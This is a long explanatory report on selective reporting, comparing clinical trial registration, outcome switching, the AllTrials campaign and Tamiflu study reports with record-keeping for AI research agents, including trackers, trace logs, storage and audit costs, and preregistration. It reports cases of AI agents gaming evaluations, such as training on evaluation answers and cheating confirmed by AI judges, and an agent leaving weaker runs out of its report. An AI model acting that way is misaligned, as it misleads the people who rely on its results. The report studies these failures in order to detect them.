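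Registering a trial did not guarantee an honest paper. Two registered trials of the drug desvenlafaxine each failed. The company combined them in one article, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and got a positive result. The article disclosed the two separate failures only on the fifth page of its results section.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reports a much larger change. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of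 the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration stopped researchers from picking the most successful of several outcomes. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have looked successful, almost exactly the old rate.

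Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot establish cause, since much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, for instance, which left less room for a new treatment to help. They counted a trial as preregistered if it was in the registry before its results were published. But funding for 18 of the 25 trials had begun before the registry opened, so most of those 18 were probably under way before anyone could have registered them. A late entry can still bind researchers who haven't seen their data, but the paper doesn't show how many were in that position.

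The later trials also measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Most of the early successes concerned intermediate measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths or events such as heart attacks. This difference doesn't explain the whole decline. Among trials whose main outcome was deaths or events of that kind, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards. Registration is a plausible cause of part of the remaining decline, but the study can't show how much it contributed.

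### Outcomes that changed on the way to the journal

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether registration had stopped researchers from switching outcomes a decade after the editors' rule. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those promised before the trial began, in a protocol or, if none was available, in the registry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change.

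The papers correctly reported 76% of the promised primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes trials that left out only one secondary outcome, and a trial may promise a dozen. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a promised primary outcome altogether, which is far more serious. The team did not judge whether any change made the treatment look better, but they cite a 2015 review of similar audits. In that review, the studies that looked into this found that switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials.

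All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a short, factual correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* put all the letters they received online.

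Some editors disputed the standard itself. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. This view has some merit, because a trial can have a dozen minor outcomes and a paper has limited space. But readers can't tell which changes an editor has judged harmless unless the paper declares them.

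Checking was slow, taking between one and seven hours per trial before a second researcher and a senior clinician reviewed the work. The checkers were accurate, with two known errors in 756 reported discrepancies. But they were volunteers from outside the journals, and the editors had always had access to the same evidence.

### Late and missing results

Many trials also miss their reporting deadlines. In 2012 an audit cited by AllTrials found that only a fifth of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov had reported results within a year of finishing. More recent figures are better, though they cover a different group of trials, which were publicly funded and had an explicit duty to report. According to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, researchers posted results on time for about half of the trials that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)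 funded between 2019 and 2022, and registered up to 16–18% of them late.

The status field in a registry entry can also hide a delay. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which 29.5% of trials had no results four years after completion. Some researchers had deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid the deadline. An AI developer could do much the same by leaving an unwelcome run marked "in progress" in a run list.

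*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum US fine for violations at $14,724 per study per day. But the FDA rarely imposed fines, and Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected. An official audit that year found that the NIH had failed to ensure its own trials complied. The NIH has since sent over 300 letters about possible violations.

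Public pressure sometimes did more to improve reporting than fines that were never imposed. A public website tracks which trials have overdue results, and one person interviewed about it told Clinical Trials Arena that British reporting changed "like night and day" between about 2018 and 2020, once politicians took an interest. The interviewee said large drug companies were good at reporting results once a rule was in force, though the quality of what they reported was not always good, and was less sure that universities had done the same.

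Registration fell short because it produced evidence of selective reporting but made no one responsible for checking it. Journals had the registry number for each manuscript but seldom compared the manuscript with the registry entry. The FDA knew which results were overdue but did not collect the fines. Readers could make the comparison themselves, but only for properly registered trials, and each one took several hours.

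### What AllTrials asked for

Before he led the work on switched outcomes, the British doctor Ben Goldacre helped to start AllTrials, a campaign to have every trial registered and every result reported. It began in January 2013 as a joint project of Goldacre, the *BMJ*, the charity Sense about Science, the Cochrane Collaboration (which reviews medical evidence) and several other bodies. The campaign's plan lists four levels of information, with a different demand for each.

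| Level | What it contains | What AllTrials demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The trial's existence and a summary of its plan | An entry for every trial, before the first participant joins |
| Summary results | Results for the primary and secondary outcomes, side effects, statistical analyses | Publication on the registry within a year of the trial's end |
| Full report | Detailed methods, analyses and results | Publication wherever someone has produced one, with patients' details removed |
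| Individual patient data | A line of data for every participant | No public release |

AllTrials also wanted researchers to register and report old trials of treatments that doctors still used. A rule that covered only new trials would have left the evidence for most of today's medicines incomplete for decades.

The campaign narrowed its demand for full reports during its first year. In February 2013, HIV Treatment Bulletin's *“AllTrials” campaign for publication of full research results* described the aim as publishing full clinical study reports, the long documents that companies prepare for regulators, from all trials. In its later plan, the campaign asks for these reports only where they already exist, and accepts a much shorter document that meets the CONSORT standard from researchers who never had to write one. It did not want a small university team to have to produce a thousand-page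 report that no regulator had requested.

Twenty thousand people signed the AllTrials petition in the first month, and research funders such as the Wellcome Trust and the UK's Medical Research Council joined the campaign. Lane later put the total at 95,000 people and 750 organisations, most of them patient groups, in *Supporting AllTrials to encourage the registration and reporting of all clinical trials*. Patients gave the campaign its strongest moral argument, because they had accepted the risks of a trial to add to medical knowledge and an unreported trial added nothing to it.

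The most surprising supporter was GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), one of the largest drug companies, which promised to release results going back to its formation in 2000. Some doctors objected to working with a company that had withheld data. Goldacre agreed that it had, but welcomed its support because other firms could no longer call the campaign's demands impossible.

Much of the industry was hostile. In Sense About Science USA's *The Story of AllTrials*, Goldacre recalls companies insisting that the problem was already solved and warning that the campaign would put medical records on the internet and destroy innovation. This is an opponent's summary of the companies' case. According to the same account, more than 300 industry lobbyists in Brussels worked against transparency while the European Union rewrote its law on trials. Thousands of the campaign's supporters wrote to their representatives,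 and five or six members of the European Parliament later told the organisers that the letters had helped. Goldacre also thought it was unfair that the public focused on industry, since universities were just as bad at reporting.

The new European law passed with a requirement to post summary results. In April 2015 the WHO called for all trials to be registered and their results reported within a year, and it included past trials after the campaign pressed it to. Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign* lists a change in UK law as the latest gain. Since 28 April 2026, sponsors of drug trials in the UK have had to register them, publish summaries of the results and offer those summaries to the participants. Offenders can be fined, imprisoned or refused permission for future trials.

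It is hard to say how much of this AllTrials caused. The US law and the editors' rule came years earlier, and most accounts of the campaign's influence come from the people who ran it. The British law is too recent to know whether it will be enforced better than the American one. The threat of having future trials refused is promising, though, because a sponsor who wants to run another trial has to go back to the same authorities.

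### What the Tamiflu reports contained

The dispute over Tamiflu, an influenza drug, tested whether full trial reports add anything to published papers. Governments had stockpiled Tamiflu for a pandemic. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion before the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and the doctors' magazine Pulse puts British spending at almost £424 million for about 40 million doses. Health agencies expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital.

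Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these expectations to a single 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The FDA knew of the same trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and it made Roche say so on the label. Other government agencies continued to claim that the drug reduced complications, and the FDA did not publicly contradict them.

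Doshi and colleagues were updating a Cochrane review of Tamiflu and wanted the full clinical study reports. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised them "within the coming days", but it then supplied only about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total. Roche said it was withholding the rest because another team was already doing a similar analysis and because the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have kept both the data and the agreement itself secret. It also questioned the reviewers' independence, told them they had all the detail they needed, and argued that judging a drug's risks and benefits was the job of regulators.

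The last argument was weaker than it sounded, because an official reviewer with the right to see everything may still see only part of it. Roche stated that it had made its full data available to health authorities. But the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, did not have the full reports of at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

The reviewers obtained tens of thousands of pages from the European agency through a freedom of information request. After four years of campaigning with the *BMJ*, they also got full reports from Roche. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) was based on 107 reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. The reports for the 46 trials in the review ran to more than 160,000 pages, about 3,500 per trial.

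In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, but it had no significant effect on hospital admissions. The share of patients who reported pneumonia was one percentage point lower with the drug, but nobody had confirmed those cases with an X-ray. In the five trials that used a more detailed form to diagnose pneumonia, the effect was not significant. The drug raised the share of adults who vomited by about 4.6 percentage points. When healthy people took it as a precaution, fewer of them developed influenza symptoms, but psychiatric side effects rose by about one percentage point.

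Some of what the reports revealed was missing from the papers altogether. Doshi and colleagues learned how many trials there had been, and found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had reported none. They also learned what the placebos contained, which mattered because the placebos may not have been inactive. And they could see why a case of pneumonia counted in one place as a complication of influenza and in another as a side effect. Someone deciding whether the drug prevents pneumonia needs to know how cases were classified, and no list of trials would have included that.

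Even with the full reports, Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials did not settle whether the drug reduces complications, because no trial had defined pneumonia. Wendy Barclay, an influenza virologist at Imperial College London, thought the review might still be missing evidence in the drug's favour, and a critic quoted in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate". The reviewers released all 107 reports to the public in April 2014, so their critics could argue from the same documents.

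Tamiflu was an extreme case, but full reports are usually much more informative than papers. Germany's institute for assessing treatments checked whether documents from its drug evaluations gave complete information on 12 basic points of method and results, such as how patients were assigned to groups and what side effects occurred. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that clinical study reports were complete on 90% of the points, entries in results registries on 51% and journal papers on 46%. The short structured summary on a registry was thus about as informative as a full journal article and takes far less time to read.

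### Publishing the reports in Europe

Companies give three main reasons for keeping study reports confidential: the reports may identify patients, they may contain commercial secrets, and rivals may search them for isolated figures that make a drug look bad. Doshi and colleagues replied that companies can black out patients' details. They argued that trade secrets matter less once a drug is on sale, and they found none in the lightly redacted reports that the European agency had released to them. They added that anyone who wants to re-analyse the data can register a plan first, which makes it harder to pick out convenient numbers.

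The European Medicines Agency had been releasing reports on request since about 2010. In October 2014 it adopted Policy 0070, under which it would publish them on its website without waiting for a request. The policy applied to new applications from January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. Before publication, the company anonymises patients' details and marks any passage it considers commercially confidential. The agency decides which of those passages to black out. It does not publish the line-by-line patient data.

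Publishing at this scale takes staff, and the programme was easy to interrupt. Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and in December 2018 it suspended publication, later making an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. For almost five years, anyone who wanted the reports on most new drugs had to request them. Publication resumed in September 2023, starting with medicines that contained a new active substance.

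Companies also challenged the release of reports in court. PTC Therapeutics, an American firm, argued that the entire report on a trial of its muscular dystrophy drug, Translarna, was confidential. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument, and on the same day it ruled against the drug company MSD in a similar case about a veterinary medicine. A company must point to particular passages and explain how their release would harm it, because there is no general presumption that such reports are secret. These cases concerned reports that someone had requested, but the principle also supports publishing reports without a request, because the company must justify each redaction.

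The court could be strict because the companies had already submitted the reports to a public authority to sell a drug. AI developers mostly don't have to submit such reports, and a run list may record the very settings they want to keep secret.

### How far the comparison with AI research goes

Selective reporting misleads readers in the same way whether a company hides a failed trial or an agent leaves out 39 weaker recipes. Medicine's experience also suggests that reviewers need both a list that includes the failures and a dated statement of what the researchers meant to measure. The Institute of Medicine's *Developing a National Registry of Pharmacologic and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2006) set the goal of linking every trial that begins to a reported outcome, while protecting commercially sensitive data where necessary. A run list would similarly link every experiment an agent starts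 to a reported outcome.

AI research can produce far more work to check than medicine does, however. The 74 trials of 12 antidepressants spanned some fifteen years. Anthropic's agents produced 1,601 methods in the main searches of one study, and each training run lasted about half an hour. If a person needed as long to check a method as Goldacre and colleagues spent on a trial, checking them all would take 1,600 to 11,200 hours, or roughly one to six years of full-time work. Reviewers would have to leave most of that work to AI auditors, which produce false alarms.

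Trials are also hard to hide. Before a company can begin one, it needs hospitals, patients, an ethics committee and usually a regulator's permission, and any of these can insist on a registry number. Nobody outside an AI laboratory has to approve a run. A developer could try 40 recipes in private, register the winner as a new idea, and run it again. For a drug company, doing the same with trials would be slow and expensive, and many people would know about it. A registration date is therefore weaker evidence that the plan came before the results for an AI agent's experiment than for a trial.

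Changes of plan are also weaker evidence of dishonesty in AI research than in medicine. A trial usually follows a protocol fixed months earlier, so a change of primary outcome is a warning sign, whereas an AI agent normally changes its plan as it works. Software can still register each step, as Anthropic's did with its mini-papers, but that does not by itself determine in advance how the winning run will be chosen.

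Disclosure is easier in AI research in some ways. A clinical study report takes months of skilled work, whereas an agent's log accumulates as it runs. Most logs contain no patient details to redact, although they may hold other personal data. A reviewer who doubts a result can often run the code again within a day, which nobody can do with a trial of 400 people. But the campaigners' argument about the sacrifice of volunteers doesn't apply to a training run, so the case for disclosure has to rest on what happens to people who rely on the result.

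Medicine never required researchers to disclose everything they tried. A company may screen thousands of compounds in the laboratory before it gives one to a patient, and the registries hold no record of them. Even phase 1 trials are exempt from the American law. The strictest rules apply to later trials, which test a chosen treatment on new patients. The nearest equivalent in AI research is a held-out test of the winning method. Under the same rules, AI developers would have to register that test and report its result whatever it was, but they could keep most of the earlier search private. Medicine can leave early work undisclosed because a regulator requires a separate trial before it approves a drug. Many AI papers report a score from the search itself, with no later test, so the abandoned runs are part of the evidence for their claims.

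## What do experiment-tracking tools keep, and what does it cost to keep and read everything?

Most machine-learning teams already have something close to a run list, because the software they use to compare experiments writes one as they work. Storing that list costs almost nothing, and storing an agent's trace logs costs little more. Trained weights take up nearly all the space. Reading the logs costs much more than storing them, and having people read every one could cost far more than the research did.

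### What tracking tools record

MLflow and Weights & Biases are two widely used experiment trackers. Once a researcher adds a few lines to a training script, the tracker creates a new entry each time the script runs. MLflow, which is open source, gives the entry an identifier and records who started the run, when it began, when and how it ended, and usually which version of the code it used. Weights & Biases, a commercial service, also records the script's printed output, the installed software packages, GPU usage, and any recent code changes not yet in the project's version history.

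Both tools can automatically collect settings and scores from popular training libraries. Otherwise, the script has to send them to the tracker. A person or an agent has to supply the purpose of the run and the rule for choosing a winner.

Runs can easily go missing from such a record. Users can delete them, though MLflow only hides a deleted run until someone purges the database. Before then, an administrator can restore it. A quick trial on a laptop may never reach the shared server, because the script didn't call the tracker or because nobody uploaded the results. If a script trains ten models in a loop and sends only the best score, the tracker will show a single run.

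Trackers also record how a run ended but not why. Unless someone adds a note, run 24 in the invented list of chatbot recipes would look the same whether the agent stopped it because of a poor score or to free the processor for something else.

### What a trace log adds

The trace log may contain the missing reason. One common format comes from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing AI models. An Inspect log begins with the task, the model, the settings, the software versions and a status showing whether the test was completed, failed or was cancelled. For each test item, it then gives the messages, every tool call with its output, the score and any error. If an agent working in Inspect had stopped run 24, a reader could find the command that stopped it, the scores the agent had seen by then and any explanation the agent wrote.

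The explanation may be incomplete, because some AI companies return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. For *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. In one set of 312 sessions, reasoning made up 8.7 million of the 25.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models generated.

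Raw logs also need cleaning. Claude Code, one of the agents in the study, repeats earlier messages in its log each time it saves the conversation, so anyone counting tokens has to remove the duplicates first. One field, which should have shown how much text the model's host newly stored for reuse, was zero for every request.

### Publishing the failures

Some developers have published their working records, including the failures. In 2022 Meta released a logbook of more than a hundred pages with OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The engineers on duty recorded crashed machines, sudden jumps in the training error, restarts and changes of settings. Over about two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. The diary entries give reasons that a tracker would miss, but a reader who wanted to count the attempts would have to reconstruct them from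 those entries.

Marin, an open project that Stanford researchers launched in 2025 to build language models, uses a more systematic method. Before an experiment, a researcher opens a public page describing the idea and the plan. The code goes through public review, and the page links to live training curves. If the experiment fails, the page stays up. In its account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, the team describes jumps in the training error, attempted repairs that didn't work and a change to the model's design partway through. Outsiders can see the dated plan and the result in one place, though trials that researchers run before opening a page can still go unrecorded.

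Builders of research agents usually release less. Of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 67% disclosed their attempts and how they selected a result, and 38% released random seeds or execution traces. The 38% overstates how many published their logs, because it includes any system that released only seeds. Seeds help someone repeat a reported run, but they don't show what happened in the other runs. The shares are similar without the five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials science. Of the remaining 19, 12 (63%) disclosed their attempts and selection, and 8 (42%) released seeds or traces. The survey also counted code as released without testing whether it still ran.

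Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka released more than most researchers do. They published one row for each of 584 agent sessions, and their tables include three sessions that never started because a server rejected the agent's requests. For the two larger of their three studies, they also published every version of the code the agents delivered and a verdict, with reasons, on each suspected breach of the rules. They left out 43 gigabytes of logs and container state (the contents of the isolated computing environment in which each agent worked).

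Each row covers a whole session, in which the agent could run up to 40 counted experiments, so the 584 rows could represent as many as 23,360 runs. Anyone who requires a run list has to define what counts as a run, or an agent's entire search may be listed on one line.

### How much space each layer takes

Storing the missing 43 gigabytes would cost about 30 cents a month at Backblaze, a cloud storage company whose standard price is $6.95 per terabyte per month. A more likely obstacle than cost is that GitHub, where the researchers published their data, isn't designed for files on that scale.

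Anthropic's August study provides a larger example. The paper on it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers 1,601 methods for training models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Suppose the developer kept one trained model for each method. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, each model takes up 4 to 14 gigabytes, and

1,601 × 4 GB = 6.4 TB, while 1,601 × 14 GB = 22.4 TB.

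The trace-log figure is the average for the 584 flight-delay sessions and includes container state. The sizes of the other layers below are estimates.

| Layer | Size per method | Total for 1,601 | Monthly cost at $6.95 per TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run list | 1 KB | 1.6 MB | Under 1 cent |
| Mini-papers and code | 100 KB | 160 MB | Under 1 cent |
| Training curves and a score for each test question | 500 KB | 0.8 GB | Under 1 cent |
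| Training data | 2 MB | 3.2 GB | 2 cents |
| Trace logs and working files | 74 MB | 118 GB | 82 cents |
| Trained weights | 4–14 GB | 6.4–22.4 TB | $45–$156 |

The total for the weights is probably in the lower half of its range, because four of the ten alignment failures involved models of about 2 billion parameters and only two involved models of 7 billion. If the agents had tried the same number of methods on each failure, the weights would fill about 11 terabytes.

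They might also take up far less space. The rules allowed low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, an adapter of rank r stores two thin matrices with r × (m + n) numbers in total, instead of m × n. With a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million, or 1.6%. If every method had used adapters like this, 11 terabytes would shrink to less than 200 gigabytes, plus one copy of each original model.

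Larger models quickly reverse that saving. In two week-long searches, the agents submitted 341 versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and at least 227 of a 72-billion-parameter one. Full copies of those 568 models would take up about 54 terabytes, more than twice the highest estimate for the 1,601 smaller ones. Checkpoints from which training can resume are several times larger because they include the optimiser's internal numbers, but a reviewer seldom needs such checkpoints.

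### Storage compared with compute

The research cost much more than a year of storage. Five agents worked on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours, a total of at most 2,400 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model calls at about $4 an hour, so the calls cost at most about $9,600. Training took roughly 800 hours on a single graphics processor, which adds $2,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. That brings the total to about $12,000 before evaluation. Anthropic spent $22 per agent-hour on its April study, including training. At that rate, the August searches would have cost about $53,000.

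Keeping all the weights for a year would cost $530 to $1,870, or 4% to 16% of the lower total. Keeping everything else would cost about $10, or less than 0.1%. An academic lab could reasonably object to the price of storing every set of weights, but neither a lab nor a company can reasonably object to the price of storing run lists and logs.

Storage prices vary with how quickly and how publicly the data must be available. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists public storage from $12 per terabyte per month in its *Changelog* (2026). When several files share content, the site stores that content only once. This should save space on logs that repeat earlier messages, but probably less on fully retrained weights, because training can change numbers throughout the file. Amazon's cheapest archive costs about $1 per terabyte per month, but standard retrieval costs about $20 per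 terabyte and typically takes up to 12 hours.

Sending weights to a reviewer can cost as much as storing them for a year. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists a charge of $0.09 per gigabyte for data sent out to the internet, in an example for Ireland. At that rate, sending the weights of all 1,601 models would cost about $580 to $2,000. AWS waives the charge when data moves to one of its own services in the same region, even under another customer's account, so a reviewer who rented AWS computers in that region could test the models without paying for the transfer.

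Teams that keep data on their own disks may pay more. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive* reports that academics and the Internet Archive are struggling to find hard drives or paying extremely high prices for them.

### What someone can make again

Most of the weights don't need to be kept, because anyone with the code, settings, data and original model can train them again. Half an hour of training at $3 an hour costs $1.50, while storing one of the smaller models costs between 33 cents and $1.17 a year. Storing a single model is therefore cheaper at first, but a reviewer is unlikely to need all 1,601, and retraining 20 would cost $30.

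Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show how useful this can be. Their main score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a late flight above one that left on time. They retrained all 464 programs that had received a score in their two larger studies, and the new models' scores were typically within 0.0002 of the originals. When they tested these models on a million flights from a later year, the average gain over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 programs that had followed the rules did worse than the starting program. Anyone with the released code and data could repeat that test without the saved models.

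Neural networks are harder to reproduce than the decision-tree models in that study, because results can vary even with the same seed, and retraining may not recover the exact model behind a reported score. A developer should therefore keep the selected model, the other finalists and any rejected model that supports a claim in the paper. Storage also makes sense for large models, since keeping one with 72 billion parameters costs about $1 a month, almost certainly much less than retraining it would.

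The training data is worth keeping for the same reason. In the August study, 74% of the methods trained a model partly on text that the model had generated, and generating it again could produce different text. The datasets were small, with a median of about 300 examples for social bias and 2,800 for hallucination. For large public datasets, a link to the exact version is enough.

Original scores also belong in the permanent record, even though someone could test the models again. The agents and researchers used those scores, including any lucky errors, to choose the winning methods. A second test would produce different errors, so it wouldn't show the reviewer why one method had beaten another. Container state is easier to give up if the record names the exact software versions and the developer has saved any files that exist nowhere else.

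Nobody can regenerate an agent's trace log. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times with the same instructions, data and budget. Scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores. Companies that host models can also change them without notice. Running the agent again would therefore produce a different search, with its own abandoned runs, and would not explain the choices in the first one.

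### The cost of reading

Trace logs are cheap to keep but expensive to read. The transcripts in the August study were too long for an AI monitor to read at once. In one session of the flight-delay study, the text the model had to process at each step grew to 164,000 tokens. The estimates below therefore assume that a transcript has between 200,000 and 1 million tokens. They also assume 75 words per 100 tokens, a human reading speed of 250 words a minute, 75 words per line of the run list and 2,000 words per mini-paper. Human reading is priced at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, and AI reading at $5 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 5.

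| Material for all 1,601 methods | A person at $150 an hour | An AI auditor at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Run list | 8 hours, $1,200 | $0.80 |
| Mini-papers | 213 hours, $32,000 | $21 |
| Transcripts of 200,000 tokens | 16,000 hours, $2.4 million | $1,600 |
| Transcripts of 1 million tokens | 80,000 hours, $12 million | $8,000 |

A person could read the run list in a day, but reading every transcript would take at least eight years of full-time work, even without checking anything. Chen and colleagues required mini-papers partly because their agents produced far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them. Reading all the mini-papers takes about five weeks, which may be reasonable before a major decision but not for an ordinary conference paper.

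An AI auditor that reads each transcript once would cost a large fraction of the $12,000 spent on the research if the transcripts are long. An auditor that investigates as it reads would cost more, because an agent processes its own growing transcript again at every step. In 312 of the flight-delay sessions, the agents read 1.86 billion tokens and wrote 25.1 million. At the price of Claude Opus 5, that would cost about $32 a session, or $8 if the model's host could reuse 90% of the input from a cache at a discount. An equally long investigation of each of the 1,601 methods would cost about $51,000, or $12,000 with the discount.

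The cache discount is not guaranteed. On one model, a session with Claude Code cost an average of $1.86, compared with $0.08 for an agent called pi. The cache supplied at most 11% of Claude Code's input. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka attribute a factor of about nine in the cost difference to the cache, and the rest to Claude Code's use of more tokens.

Checking an AI auditor's false alarms can cost more than running the auditor. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested for detecting post-hoc selection wrongly flagged 27% of sound papers. With the same error rate on transcripts, an auditor would flag 432 of 1,601 even if none contained a fault. Checking those by hand, at an hour each, would cost about $65,000. Checking only the 39 transcripts in which the August study's AI judges confirmed cheating would cost under $6,000, but it would not uncover any cases the judges missed.

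Reviewers can also use ordinary software to pick out what deserves a closer look. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic checks on the code delivered in each session. One looked for programs that trained on answers meant only for evaluation, and the other for programs that used information from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Claude then read the flagged code and drafted verdicts, for which the researchers took responsibility. They confirmed ten violations in the set of 312 sessions, including those in the seven highest-scoring sessions.

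These checks needed the code but not the agents' messages. A simpler check, which compared only two scores from each session, would have rejected two sessions that followed the rules and missed two that had trained on evaluation answers. But code checks find only the kinds of violation their designers thought to look for.

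## How can a reviewer tell that a record is complete?

The party under review usually keeps the log. If a developer hands over a list of 40 runs, the reviewer can't tell from the list whether there was a 41st. The software may never have recorded the missing run, someone may have deleted it, or it may be in a folder that nobody searched. Several techniques make such gaps harder to create or easier to find, but even together they can't prove that a record is complete.

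### Plans fixed before the results

The easiest way to check that a record is complete is to compare it with a dated plan that lists the runs to expect. Only the original plan could reveal the four runs that Claude Fable 5's own completeness check had missed. Trial registries and the frozen mini-papers in Anthropic's August study work the same way. But a plan records only what the researchers had promised by its date, so a reviewer can't use it to find runs they had already tried by then.

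In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the subjects, for example as players in economic games. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the rules for discarding answers. They would also disclose how many prompts they had tried, which models they had tested, and whether early results had shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across models would have to name all the models beforehand and report results for each.

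The template allows plans that depend on results. For example, a researcher might register a rule that the next stage will give the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Rules like this would suit a research agent better than a fixed list of runs.

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem using anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of one experiment. An index of the effect ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, depending on which versions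 they chose. The demonstration doesn't test whether the template would have prevented this.

Vaccaro also concedes that a researcher could search widely and then register only the version that worked. The template guards against this with a disclosed history and a statement that data collection has not begun, but both depend on the researcher's honesty. Vaccaro argues that lying becomes riskier when researchers must also share their raw outputs and code. That seems right for outputs that someone else could check.

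### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a rule that depends less on trust. It applies to research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to label texts. Researchers choose their prompts, settings and analysis using current models, then register them along with criteria for which future models qualify. They run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Researchers without early access to that model cannot have tested configurations on it beforehand to find one that gives the result they want.

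Thomas and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers treated them all as human-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

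On the reviews, 17 of the 23 configurations that had produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next, as did 32 of 44 on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment and waited for the next eligible model, on which 6 of 7 false effects disappeared. Someone who registered on a random day in the period they studied would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

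The full table of diary results suggests why the rule works. Of its 184 valid results, 44 (24%) crossed the threshold, and 12 of those 44 configurations (27%) crossed it again on the next model. A configuration that had produced a false effect once was hardly more likely than any other to produce one again. Testing on a new model is therefore an almost independent check, much as retesting a winning score on new questions is.

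But a fresh draw does little to protect readers if the researcher can make several and report only one. Grok 4.20, the first model released after the registration, gave a false effect with two of the 11 configurations on the reviews and three on the diaries. Someone who had privately registered all 11 could have published any of those five results as a confirmed prediction. Thomas and colleagues discuss this danger and point to partial remedies at two registries. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo.

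The rule is also weaker when the company under review is an AI company, because it can use its own next model before anyone else. The confirming model would then have to come from a competitor.

### An agent that commits its own plans

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the research agent commits its plans to a version-control system before it runs its experiments. It also has instructions to add to its records without rewriting them. An AI reviewer from another company then reruns the study from those records and checks that the plans came before the results.

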